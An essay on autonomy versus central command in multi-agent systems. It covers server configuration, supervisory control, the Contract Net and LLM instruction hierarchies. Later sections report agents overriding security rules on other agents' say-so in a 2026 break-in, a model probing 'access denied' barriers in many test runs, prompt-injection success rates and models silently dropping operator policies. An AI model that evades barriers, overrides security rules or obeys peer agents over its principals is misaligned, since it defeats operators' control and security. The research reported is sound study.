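# Autonomous agents and central command in multi-agent systems

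## Agents, controllers and what it means to act independently

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that work in the same environment, where one agent's actions can affect the others or a result they share. An agent is a bounded process that senses, keeps some internal state and acts; it may be software, a robot, a person or an organisation. This definition is broad. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007) quotes the account of agents by Franklin and Graesser, who count a thermostat as an agent but not a payroll program.

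Some multi-agent systems have a controller, a party outside the agents that sends them commands meant to determine what they do. In others, each agent decides what to do, and an outside signal affects an agent's behaviour only if the agent accepts it. People who build and study these systems disagree about which arrangement works better, and their disagreement is hard to follow because they use "autonomous" and "independent" to mean several different things.

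### A hundred servers

Suppose a company must keep the same security settings on 100 servers: an outdated login program removed, remote access closed to the administrator account, and only two firewall ports open. It could use a push design, in which a central machine connects to each server and sends it commands. Or it could use a pull design, in which the company publishes a file describing the correct settings, and a small program on each server periodically fetches the file, checks the server against it and fixes any differences.

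Both designs are in everyday use. The software company Red Hat describes them as fundamentally different ways to set up machines, and Redgate's *PowerShell Desired State Configuration*, a guide to a tool for Windows servers, covers a push mode and a pull mode in the same product. OpenGitOps, a set of open standards for managing systems from a stored description, requires programs to pull the description automatically and keep trying to make the machine match it. The configuration tool CFEngine makes repairs every five minutes by default, according to CFEngine's *Benefits of agent-based configuration management* (2024), and continues when the central machine is offline.

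The push design is an example of central command, in which one controller decides the actions of many agents and relies on them to comply. Each command is a message, meaning a signal from another party that the agent receives as an input. In the pull design, the published file is the message, though the server has to fetch it.

An agent's policy is the rule that takes it from what it has observed so far to its next action. On a pull server the policy runs roughly like this: if the file lists a port as closed and the port is open, close it. (Administrators call the published file a policy too, with some reason, since the file supplies half of that rule.)

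Compliance means doing what a command or rule requires, for whatever reason. If the controller sends "close port 23" to a server that closed port 23 an hour earlier, the server complies, but the command changes nothing. An agent can therefore comply with every command even if the controller has no influence on it.

### The intervention test

Suppose the controller sends each of 100 servers a repair command at two every morning, and each server also has a timer set for two. The logs will show 100 commands followed by 100 repairs whether or not the commands matter. Finding out whether they do requires an intervention in which someone changes only the controller's message, holds the server's internal state and other inputs fixed, and checks whether the server's action changes.

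*Axioms of causal relevance* (Galles and Pearl, 1997) formalizes this idea. It distinguishes the claim that learning X gives no new information about Y once Z is known from the claim that changing X will not alter Y while Z stays fixed. Only the second claim is about causes. In the paper's example, someone who finds a garden sprinkler on may infer that the season is dry, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about the season.

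An agent's action can be written as *a* = *f*(*s*, *o*, *m*), where *s* is its internal state, *m* is the controller's message and *o* is its other inputs. The agent is causally independent of the controller if *f*(*s*, *o*, *m*) = *f*(*s*, *o*, *m′*) for all *s*, *o*, *m* and *m′*. For an agent that chooses partly at random, the same condition applies to the probability of each action.

The test is easy to get wrong, for example by holding too much fixed. Galles and Pearl prove that, in models whose causal structure does not depend on numerical coincidence, X is irrelevant to Y given Z exactly when Z blocks every causal path from X to Y. If the message works by writing something into the server's memory, and the experimenter then holds that memory fixed, the message will appear to have no effect. The state to hold fixed is the one the server was in when the message arrived.

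Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, describe two more pitfalls. Averaging across situations can hide a real effect. If a message makes the receiver do one thing in half the situations and the opposite in the other half, the effects cancel out and the message seems to do nothing. Cutting the channel can make useless messages seem useful, because a neural network may fail on an unfamiliar input, such as a blank. Swapping one ordinary message for another is safer.

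Their experiment also shows that agents can appear to communicate when their messages have almost no effect on the receiver. The researchers trained pairs of learning agents on simple games in which a table gives each player a payoff for every combination of actions. Before acting, the agents could exchange messages that had no direct effect on the payoffs. When the payoffs changed at random each round, the messages came to carry information about what the sender would do next. But when the researchers changed only the message, its influence on the receiver stayed within 2% of the value for no effect in about 89% of games with two actions per player and 99.9% of games with eight. The link between a sender's message and its own action survived even when every message was replaced with a random one before delivery. It nearly vanished when messages and actions were given separate networks, because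 the link had come from using the same network to produce both.

### No effect, or no effect without acceptance

The condition above is strict causal independence, meaning that changing the controller's message, with all else held fixed, does not change what the agent does. Many writers mean something weaker, such as independence in the veto sense, where the controller's message can change what the agent does only if the agent accepts it.

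An agent does not need a mind to accept or reject what it is sent. On a server, a few lines of code can check whether a new file carries the company's signature and leaves remote access closed. The server applies the file if it passes and otherwise ignores it. In *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures*, Huber describes software agents built from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions in much this way. Each layer of reasoning between the outside world and the agent's goals is a chance to accept or reject what comes in. Huber also considers an agent that is autonomous in the strict sense, meaning that outsiders cannot influence it at all, and remarks that it would probably be "completely sociopathic".

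The pull servers fail the strict test, because changing one line of the published file changes how all 100 servers behave once they have fetched it. They may still pass in the veto sense. An engineer who calls them independent means that nobody can force a setting on them, and a critic who replies that the company can change all of them by editing one file is also right. In much of the argument about autonomous agents, one side says that the agents are independent in the veto sense and the other denies that they are independent in the strict sense.

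The weakness of the veto sense is that almost anything can satisfy it. Even a push server runs a program that admits the controller's connection when the key is right, and one could call that acceptance. *Information and Causality in Promise Theory* (Burgess, 2020) deliberately adopts this broad sense, treating every agent as causally independent at the start and allowing outside influence only where the agent has agreed to receive it. The veto seems to make a practical difference only if the check would reject some command and the controller cannot rewrite the check by sending a command.

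An agent can also be independent in one behaviour and not in another. A server might take its firewall rules from the company but decide for itself when to compress old logs. Burgess therefore attaches causal independence to each promise an agent makes (each statement of what it intends about its own behaviour) rather than to the agent as a whole. Castelfranchi (1995) had already argued in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* that autonomy is a relation, so anyone asking whether a server is autonomous must also specify from whom and in what respect.

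### Four things called autonomy

Research on AI agents has not settled on a meaning for autonomy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) finds that every definition of an AI agent includes autonomy, but that the field has no standard way to classify or measure it. The word is used for at least four different properties, and a server can have any one of the four without the others.

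*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts without human intervention. Autonomy is high if the agent decides and executes alone, and low if it often pauses for approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has a similar definition and treats the amount of user involvement as a design decision. A basic pull server running unattended overnight is autonomous in this sense, but it applies whatever is in the file it pulls, serves a purpose the company chose, and does the same thing as 99 identical machines.

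*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) allows an autonomous agent to take goals from its user and signals from a platform, as long as the agent remains the main place where decisions are made. By this standard, being able to refuse some commands is not enough to make an agent autonomous. For example, a company might run 100 push servers with the same built-in list of commands they will not run. The list serves the company's goals, and a technician must approve everything else the servers do. Because they share the list, a refusal by one server predicts a refusal by the rest.

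An agent that can refuse commands may still be under someone's authority. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) reserves "autonomous" for an agent whose goals nobody retains the authority to revoke or override. By that standard, the refusing server is not autonomous if the company has the authority to overrule it, even if its list blocks commands effectively in the meantime.

In *Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno say that an autonomous agent generates its goals from motivations, which are standing preferences that are not themselves goals. Their example is greed, which specifies nothing to achieve but may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. Ordinary servers don't generate goals this way, but a hypothetical server might have a built-in preference for fast responses and run a learning program that comes up with the goal of shutting down rarely used services. Although nobody gave the server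 that goal, a technician approves each step, any command from the controller overrides the goal at once, and 99 copies with the same training arrive at the same goal. Luck and d'Inverno might not call this server autonomous, since their autonomous agents also decide which goals to adopt from others. The example shows only that generating goals and refusing commands are separate abilities.

An agent is **statistically independent** of other agents when its behaviour or failure gives no information about theirs. For example, servers in different buildings with disks from different makers have independent disk failures, even though the servers obey every command, are supervised by a technician and have no goals. Their settings are not independent, because one controller sends them all the same commands.

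Statistical independence is the property people most often assume without checking. The pull servers exchange no messages with one another, so each is causally independent of the other 99 in the strict sense. But if the published file contains an error that locks everyone out, one locked server is strong evidence that the rest are locked too. The file is a common cause, a shared source that makes agents behave or fail alike without exchanging messages. Shared code and shared training have the same effect.

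### Control before the agent runs

Suppose the company removes the fetching program and closes every channel through which a command could arrive. Each server now keeps its settings by a rule stored on its own disk, and it passes the strict test against any controller. But it still runs code that someone wrote, and it would act differently if that person had written different code. Influencing an agent through programming or training before it acts is design-time control, while commanding it as it operates is run-time control.

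Luck and d'Inverno argue that if autonomy means setting one's own goals, it cannot by definition be controlled from outside, but a designer can still choose motivations that constrain and guide the agent, so that control is "on-board". How much this reduces autonomy is disputed. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* argues that because trading programs on financial exchanges rigidly execute strategies written in advance, any society there consists of trading firms, not programs. By that reasoning, the sealed server is not autonomous. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* instead holds that an agent is autonomous from its first step if its builder keeps no authority over it, wherever its goals came from. The sealed server would be autonomous under that theory if it counts as an agent in the theory's sense and its owner has really given up authority over it.

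*Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (Dennett, 2019) distinguishes causing something from controlling it. According to Dennett, a drone pilot controls the drone because feedback loops keep the pilot informed of what each push of the joystick has done. Someone who launches an object on a ballistic path causes the whole flight but can't correct it. The sealed server's programmer is in the same position once the server is running, and may have determined everything it will ever do yet be unable to stop it doing the wrong thing.

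The pull design falls somewhere in between. If the servers fetch the file once an hour, the company can see what went wrong and publish a correction, but the correction may take up to an hour to reach them. The file works much like a stream of commands if the interval is a second, and is close to code fixed in advance if the interval is a year.

### Positions and disputed questions

There are four competing positions on agent autonomy. Defenders of central command hold that a controller who can see the whole system should decide for its agents. Many multi-agent researchers have long held that something is an agent only if it can decide and refuse. Promise theory goes further and treats every agent as impossible to command, so cooperation must depend on what each agent promises about itself. Others regard autonomy as a quantity that an observer can measure by how much of an agent's behaviour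 originates within the agent.

They disagree on three questions: how well agents can act together without exchanging messages, what a system can rely on when nothing guarantees that its agents will comply, and which design fails less often.

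## The case for central command

The main argument for central command is that a controller with all the agents' information could order them to do anything they could achieve by deciding separately, and would have other options as well.

### The information argument

In a team of *n* agents with one shared objective, each agent *i* has a policy π*ᵢ* and chooses its next action π*ᵢ*(*hᵢ*) based on *hᵢ*, everything it has observed so far. A controller that receives all the observations can use any rule that turns the whole list (*h*₁, …, *hₙ*) into one action per agent.

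One such rule is to compute π₁(*h*₁), …, πₙ(*h*ₙ) and order each agent to take the matching action. At the first step the agents then do what they would have done alone, so the environment responds with the same probabilities. The same is true at every later step, so the expected result is the same. (If a local policy chooses at random, the controller can draw the random number itself.) Since the controller can copy any set of local policies, including the best one, its best result is never worse than the best result from local policies.

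Central command may be better because the controller can also use rules that no set of local policies can reproduce. For example, two servers can't follow the rule "restart whichever server has fewer users" on their own if neither can see the other's count.

Researchers who study teams with partial information use this result routinely. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) uses the value of a centralized controller as an upper limit on what separate agents can achieve, which narrows the search for good local policies. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) proves a longer chain of such limits. The best value a team can achieve never falls as its members go from keeping their observations private to sharing them one step late, then to sharing them immediately, and then to seeing the full state of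 the environment. How much a team loses without messages depends on the task.

The argument assumes that every observation reaches the controller, every command reaches its agent, the controller has enough computing power, and the agents comply. *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) treats the team as a single controller only where agents can share observations without noise, delay or penalty. If the link to the central machine fails, a pull server can keep working alone, but the controller can no longer imitate it.

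Copying local policies takes a central controller no more computation than running them, but finding a better policy can take far more. If each of 100 servers can either restart or keep running, the controller has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations to choose from at every step, and the right choice may depend on everything all the servers have observed. In general, the controller's planning problem can be as hard as any in the complexity class PSPACE, and no known method solves the hardest of these problems quickly in every case. So the proof shows that a good central policy exists, but a real controller may have to use one that is worse than well-designed local rules.

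### Control that admits its limits

Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control theory in the 1980s for controllers that have only partial power over a system. The system, or "plant", produces a sequence of events, and the controller, or "supervisor", can block only some kinds of event. Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, point out that in the original theory the supervisor can only enable or disable events, and the plant determines which of the enabled events happens.

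For example, a machine may have four events. It can *start*, then either *finish* or *break*, and a broken machine can undergo *repair*. The supervisor can forbid a start or a repair, so those events are controllable, but it cannot forbid a finish or a breakdown.

Let *L* be the set of all event sequences the machine can produce, and *K* the set of sequences that the specification allows, including the beginnings of every allowed sequence. The specification is controllable if, for every sequence *s* in *K* and every uncontrollable event *u*,

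if *su* is in *L*, then *su* is in *K*.

In words, the condition is that no uncontrollable event can take the system from permitted behaviour to forbidden behaviour. "The machine never breaks" does not meet it, because *start* is permitted, *break* is uncontrollable, and the machine can do *start, break*, which the specification forbids. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016) makes the same point with a machine that has an uncontrollable breakdown. The only way to guarantee that this machine never breaks is never to start it.

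Small changes in wording can decide whether a rule is enforceable. Add a second machine of the same kind, and compare two rules:

- Machine 2 must never *start* while machine 1 is broken. The supervisor can enforce this, because the only event that could violate it is a start.
- Machine 2 must never *be running* while machine 1 is broken. The supervisor cannot enforce this as it stands, because machine 1 may break when both are already running. It has to adopt a stricter rule and never let the two run at the same time.

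The supervisor must also observe enough to make the right decisions. Without a sensor for breakdowns, it can't distinguish the sequence *start 1* from *start 1, break 1*, but the rule about starting machine 2 requires it to allow a start after one and forbid it after the other. A specification is called observable if it never requires different decisions in situations the supervisor can't tell apart. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) restates the central theorem: a supervisor that produces exactly the specified behaviour exists if and only if the specification is both controllable and observable.

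Reniers and Cai give the supervisor the extra power to force certain events, which then happen before any uncontrollable event can. If machine 1 always overheats before it breaks, and the supervisor can force a stop when it overheats, the supervisor can enforce "never breaks" without leaving the machine off. Reniers and Cai also give an algorithm for finding the most permissive supervisor, which forbids only what it has to.

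This case for central command seems stronger to me than the information argument because it includes a list of what the controller can't do.

Before the system runs, a designer can work out which rules the controller can guarantee. If an agent might ignore an order, the designer treats the forbidden act as another uncontrollable event and works out which rules the controller can still guarantee.

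### The benevolence assumption

Early researchers in distributed AI, the field that became multi-agent systems, mostly assumed that agents would obey. In 1985 Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth called this the benevolent agent assumption, under which agents have common or at least non-conflicting goals, so each will always try to do what another asks. Other researchers used "benevolent" for an agent that accepts every request for help. The two meanings aren't equivalent, since an agent that shares the controller's goal may have good reason to refuse an order if it knows something the controller doesn't.

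With benevolent agents, planning and acting can be separate jobs. A central node collects the agents' goals and circumstances, writes one plan for the whole group, adds waiting steps to prevent the agents from interfering with each other, and sends each agent its part. If two robots have to use the same doorway, the planner sends robot A straight through and has robot B wait until A reports that it has cleared the doorway. Neither robot has to understand the plan or negotiate who goes first.

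Critics objected that many agents will have different owners. Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994), in *Designing Conventions for Automated Negotiation*, observed that a person's software agent would have to deal with other people's agents to arrange a meeting, and with corporate agents to get information from a company database. In negotiation research of this kind, each agent has its own utility function, a numerical measure of how good an outcome is for that agent, and the design uses no measure of the good of the group. The agents bargain over who does which share of a joint plan and who gets scarce resources.

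The objection is serious for the information argument, which compares policies by a single measure of success. If the best meeting time for one owner is the worst for another, "the best result" has no meaning until somebody decides how to weigh their preferences. The argument still applies to the 100 servers, which all belong to one company.

### Orchestrators and sub-agents

Systems built from language models have brought back the central planner as an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to sub-agents. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) describes one in detail. For each subtask, the orchestrator receives the original task, the subtask's objective and summaries of any earlier results it depends on. It tracks which assignments are active and which reports have arrived. At each decision point, it sends out more sub-agents, waits, or finishes. When it finishes, it stops any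 work it no longer needs and combines the reports into a result marked resolved or unresolved, with references to the evidence. If time runs out first, it returns the findings it can support and lists the gaps.

The premises of the information argument hold only partly here. The orchestrator sees its workers' reports, which leave out most of what the workers read, so it couldn't reproduce their decisions. Its commands to the workers also lose information. The delegation rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of work, require every prompt to a sub-agent to be self-contained, and recommend resuming an existing sub-agent when it already has the relevant context. Under the same rules, sub-agents inherit the parent's tools and permissions by default, and the orchestrator must not give writing tasks to read-only sub-agents.

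### Ranking instructions by source

A language-model agent may receive text from its developer, a user, an orchestrator and a web page, all in one input. For central command to work, the model has to recognize which parts are commands and whose commands take priority. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", which ranked system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output. OpenAI later added a level for application developers between system and user.

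*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule precisely. The procedure starts with the set of all possible replies and goes down the ranking. Each level removes the replies that don't satisfy its instructions, but a level that would remove every remaining reply is ignored. If *B* is the set of replies still allowed and *C* is the set that satisfies the next level's instructions, the new set is *B* ∩ *C* when the two overlap and *B* when they don't.

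Applying this literally can discard too much. If the system message requires English and the user asks for French in under 20 words, no reply satisfies both levels, so the word limit is dropped along with the request for French. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) avoids this by comparing individual instructions, so that only the request for French is dropped. It also separates three steps at which a model can go wrong: finding the instructions, working out which ones are still active, and writing a reply that follows them.

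OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Root rules are at the top, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Instructions from OpenAI come next, followed by those from developers, then users, and finally default guidelines that context alone can override. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. An orchestrator should therefore treat a sub-agent's report that arrives as tool output as information, not as a command. This distinction mattered in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where some of OpenAI's agents took messages from other agents as permission to override their security rules.

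*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone. Early distributed AI assumed that agents would do as they were told. OpenAI is trying to train models to do so, using control at design time to make control at run time work.

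Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, it gives different degrees of trust to itself, to the businesses that build on Claude and to users, but the order is not strict. Claude may decline a task that it judges seriously unethical, even if the request comes from Anthropic, but it should not use deception or sabotage to get its way, or undermine legitimate efforts to correct it or shut it down.

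### How often models follow the ranking

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, five times each. In some tests, a system message set a rule, such as a forbidden word, and the user asked the model to break it. In others, the user gave an ordinary task and the conflicting instruction was in something the model read during the task, such as a code repository's README file. A model passed if it kept to the higher-ranking requirement.

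On average, models passed 84.6% of the conflicts between system and user and 69.6% of those between user and tool. They passed more than 96% of comparable tests that contained no conflict, so most of the failures were not due to the tasks being hard. The averages cover a wide range:

| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
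| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

Models seemed to resist planted instructions more often when the stakes were higher. They resisted 94.0% of instructions to close other customers' support tickets, but only 45.9% of those to switch the language of the reply. Adding instructions to the system message to ignore attempts to override it also raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% on a matched set of tests.

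These tests can't show why a model obeys the system message, since that message differs from the others in its position, its technical role and its label. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied the three separately while keeping the text of each instruction fixed. They collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). An operator's policy at the start of the conversation lost most of its conflicts with later instructions in every Qwen model, but in OpenAI's gpt-oss models it won most of its conflicts when the model acted on any of the instructions. On tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, all 14 models followed the policy 6 to 49 percentage points less often when it was in the real system message than when the same text came first in a labelled user message.

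Models do worse when instructions have many levels of priority. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, gave models 853 tasks with up to 12 levels, and even the leading models passed only about 40%. The scoring was strict, though. In the coding tasks, a model had to write a working program and also follow every style instruction that took priority, six on average. A model that followed each instruction 87% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all six only about 43% of the time.

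Stating the ranking more forcefully has mixed effects. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a system-level order to give one set of documents absolute precedence over the user's stored preferences, and concluded that such an order is "a bias, not a guarantee". The order brought gpt-oss close to full compliance on several kinds of conflict, but a small Llama model's compliance on factual questions fell from 52% to 41%. Better compliance also made the system less safe in one case, because the order weakened a model's tendency to refuse irreversible actions, such as deleting accounts, that the user had forbidden.

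Training has produced larger and more consistent gains. Guo and colleagues used one model to write conflicting messages, test them on the model being trained and revise the ones that failed. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, but people or graders preferred the trained model's ordinary answers slightly less often.

In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) trained two models on pairs of conflicting instructions, each to be carried out on the text of the other. For example, the system message might be an instruction to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user's message is an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system message. This artificial training improved one model's results by 34.3 points and the other's by 19.4 on realistic conflicts that were not in the training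 data.

The most recent figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports a score of 99.99% on tests of users trying to override higher-ranking instructions. Those tests use an automated attacker from the same programme that OpenAI uses in training, so the score is probably somewhat inflated. When the security company Gray Swan planted instructions in content the model would read, it estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

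A controller also wants agents to do more than follow ranked instructions. Another OpenAI test checked whether models respected barriers such as an "access denied" error. GPT-6 Astra looked for a way around them in 19% of runs, down from 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The assumption that agents comply is now much closer to true for the best models than for the average one, at least when someone has written the command down.

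### One place to inspect, correct and stop

Central command can also make a system easier to investigate and correct, even if its decisions are no better. When something goes wrong, an investigator can begin with the controller's records instead of reconstructing the reasoning of 100 separate agents, and an engineer can correct a bad rule once. *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026) proposes an orchestrator for this purpose. It checks whether the other agents' decisions jointly meet the insurer's legal, financial and operational limits, and can produce statements for auditors, but makes no business decisions itself. Such a check can catch problems that no single agent would notice, such as when every agent stays within its own risk limit but the total risk is more than the company can bear.

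A published ranking of instructions helps outsiders in a similar way. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a tool for transparency and accountability, because people can compare a model's behaviour with the document and tell whether that behaviour is intended or a mistake.

The controller's records show what it ordered, but an agent may have acted on something else. Laddha and colleagues searched replies in which a model had chosen between two conflicting instructions, and found phrases that flagged or hedged the conflict in at most 2.92% of them. An operator who read only the replies would seldom learn that the model had dropped the operator's policy. Inspection therefore has to cover the agents as well as the controller. Centralizing decisions also means that one faulty controller can mislead every agent.

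Stopping agents raises the same difficulty, since a message telling an agent to stop is also a command it may not follow. OpenAI monitors all internal use of GPT-6 Astra in which the model has access to tools, and the monitoring system alerts people who can halt the work. Halting it doesn't require the model's cooperation if the operator can end the process or withdraw its credentials.

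## How multi-agent research has defined autonomy

An operator who ends an agent's process doesn't need to know what the agent would have decided. Most of the time, though, people want their agents to keep running, and many multi-agent researchers think that making decisions is what separates an agent from other software. They have never agreed on what kind of decision this takes. Three cases show how far apart their definitions are:

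- A thermostat turns the heating on when a room falls below 19°C and off when it reaches 21°C.
- A server carries out every command its controller sends.
- An agent built on a language model maintains a company's software. It receives tasks in words, plans the steps and uses tools. Sometimes it refuses, for example when an employee tells it to delete the only backup.

### Acting without direct intervention

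*Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) defines an autonomous agent as one that works without direct intervention by people or other agents and has "some kind of control" over its actions and internal state. Autonomy is one of four properties of an agent in the paper's weak sense. The other three are communicating with other agents, responding in good time to changes in the environment, and taking the initiative in pursuing goals. Many AI researchers use a stronger sense, and also describe or build agents in terms of beliefs, intentions and obligations.

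The thermostat seems to be autonomous by this definition, since it runs all night without help and controls its own switch. According to *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, Jennings and Wooldridge accept that result and also count simple background programs, such as one that watches for new email. The obedient server is harder to classify because it works alone between commands and its own code closes the port, but every command is a direct intervention. The language-model agent counts as autonomous whenever it works unattended, and would still count if it never refused anything.

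Which systems count as autonomous depends on what "some kind of control" means. Wooldridge and Jennings discuss Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which can be described as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes people want it to. This description is consistent with everything the switch does, but Shoham objected that it gains nothing because everyone already has a simpler, mechanical one. Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires attitudes such as belief and desire.

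That rules out the light switch and presumably the thermostat. The language-model agent qualifies, because even an engineer with access to every number in the model could predict it more easily by considering what it is trying to do. But this test depends on which description people find convenient, so a system could pass it and still be unable to refuse anything.

### Method calls and requests

Programmers distinguish agents from other software more concretely. In *Frontiers of Autonomous Systems*, Omicini (2018) follows an account by James Odell in which units of software gradually gained control over more of their own workings. The earliest programs were single blocks that an operator started. Subroutines made pieces of code reusable, but other code called them and supplied their data. Objects, which bundle data with procedures called methods, control their own data, but other code still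 determines when a method runs. An agent also controls when its own procedures run.

A printer object might have a method called "print", which any part of the program with access to the object can call to run the printing code. A printer agent instead receives a message asking it to print 500 pages, and its own code determines whether to print them now, later or not at all.

A programmer can put the same check on the first line of the object's method, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. The practical difference is that code that calls a method normally assumes the method will run, while the sender of a request has to plan for a refusal.

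By this standard the obedient server is an object, even though it is a separate machine that receives messages over a network. The thermostat is a mixture of the two, because it switches on the heating without being called but can't refuse a new setting when someone turns its dial. The language-model agent is clearly an agent, because it may refuse a task it is sent.

The Contract Net, a protocol that Reid Smith published in 1980, makes refusal an ordinary step in allocating work. Suppose a manager program needs a large archive compressed overnight. It sends a call for proposals to several servers, and each replies with a bid or a refusal. Server 12 refuses because its disk is nearly full. Server 40 offers to finish by 3 a.m. and server 57 by 5 a.m. The manager accepts server 40's bid and rejects server 57's. Server 40 can compress the archive itself, or it can become a manager, split the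 archive and invite bids for the parts. It then reports the result, or sends a cancellation if it can't finish.

The manager doesn't need to know how full each disk is, because each server takes its own disk into account when it replies. The information argument for central command assumes that the controller has already collected such facts.

A contractor's freedom to refuse a task mostly ends when it bids, because a bid is a commitment in the original protocol. But the protocol sets no penalty for cancelling, so a self-interested contractor could bid for every task and carry out only the most profitable ones. In 1995, Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed an extension that sets in advance what a contractor must pay to withdraw.

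An agent can use a protocol that permits refusal without being autonomous. A server that bids on every call for bids follows the Contract Net protocol perfectly, but it is about as autonomous as a server that obeys every command. To judge whether an agent is autonomous, one has to look at how it decides on its answer.

### Castelfranchi's two filters

Castelfranchi specified what has to happen inside an autonomous agent. He began with autonomy from the environment and what he called the "Descartes problem" of how outside causes can influence behaviour without dictating it. His solution relies on the agent's goals. In a later talk, Castelfranchi (2011) explained that a stimulus matters because the agent uses it to determine whether its goal is satisfied. The agent acts if the goal is not satisfied and does nothing if it is. A report of a full disk may lead one agent to delete files but have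 no effect on another that has no goal concerning disk space.

The thermostat appears to work this way. But Castelfranchi requires a real agent to represent its goal internally, not only to act in a way that serves one. This requirement is probably meant to exclude thermostats, although a stored setting of 21°C looks like a very simple representation of a goal.

Autonomy from other agents comes in two kinds. An agent with executive autonomy can choose how to reach a goal that someone else has set. An agent with motivational autonomy has goals of its own. If a controller tells a server to free 20 gigabytes, executive autonomy lets the server decide whether to compress logs or delete temporary files, but not whether freeing the space is worthwhile.

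Castelfranchi held that executive autonomy, the freedom to choose how to reach a goal set by someone else, is not real autonomy on its own, though engineers often settle for it. Omicini quotes a US military roadmap for unmanned vehicles that separates automatic systems, which follow a path set for them, from autonomous ones, which choose their own behaviour to reach a goal set by people. Even at the roadmap's highest level, "fully autonomous", the vehicle receives its goals from humans.

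In Omicini's summary, Castelfranchi sets six conditions for full autonomy from other agents:

1. The agent has goals of its own that do not come from another agent's will.
2. It can decide between conflicting goals.
3. It can adopt goals from other agents, so others can influence it.
4. It adopts another agent's goal only by choosing it over other goals.
5. It adopts another agent's goal only if it expects this to help it achieve some goal of its own. Others can't change its goals directly and have to work through its beliefs.
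6. Others can't change its beliefs automatically either, because accepting a belief is also a decision.

The fifth and sixth conditions produce what Castelfranchi calls a "double filter". Suppose the controller tells an agent to delete the old backups by noon because the payroll system is about to run out of space. The agent first applies the belief filter, considering whether the claim about payroll is relevant and whether the source is credible. (Castelfranchi adds a third safeguard, the agent's competence about its own mental states.) If the agent accepts the claim, it then applies the goal filter, deciding whether saving payroll serves its goals better than keeping the backups. The command has no effect if either filter stops it.

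Bribes and threats affect the two filters differently because they can give someone a reason to do something, but not a reason to think that a statement is true. Castelfranchi calls this Pascal's law. A person offered $1,000 to believe that a disk is full might say that it is, but would not come to believe it. A bribe must also pass the belief filter to work, since the person must believe that the money will arrive.

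The fifth condition makes the autonomous agent self-interested, but not necessarily selfish. Software that is supposed to help people can meet this condition if one of its own goals is to make its user's work easier, because adopting the user's goals then serves its own.

However, the same reasoning could also classify the obedient server as autonomous. Its designer might say that its single goal is to do what the controller asks, and that every command serves this goal. The fourth condition excludes the server, which never weighs a command against anything else. This condition also excludes the benevolent agents of early distributed AI, if benevolence means granting every request. The first condition would exclude the server too, if a goal installed by its designer counts as coming from another agent's will. But then the language-model agent also fails that condition, and perhaps every machine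 does.

The language-model agent partly meets the conditions if they are read less strictly. When it refuses to delete the only backup, it has weighed the instruction against something else and decided against it. But attackers still got some planted instructions past the filters of even GPT-6 Astra. A developer can also change a model's beliefs and goals together by retraining it, which is the direct access that Castelfranchi rules out.

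### Autonomous from whom, and about what

Castelfranchi's view that autonomy is a relation later took a standard form. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* reports it as agent X being autonomous from agent Y about goal B. This relation is part of the theory that Castelfranchi and Falcone set out in *From Automaticity to Autonomy* (2003).

The test cases have more exact answers once we specify who is autonomous, from whom, and about what. The thermostat is autonomous from the people in the room about when to switch on the heating, but not about how warm the room should be. The obedient server ignores the other 99 servers, so it is autonomous from them about its firewall, but not from the controller. The language-model agent is autonomous from an employee about deleting the backup, but not from the developer who can retrain it.

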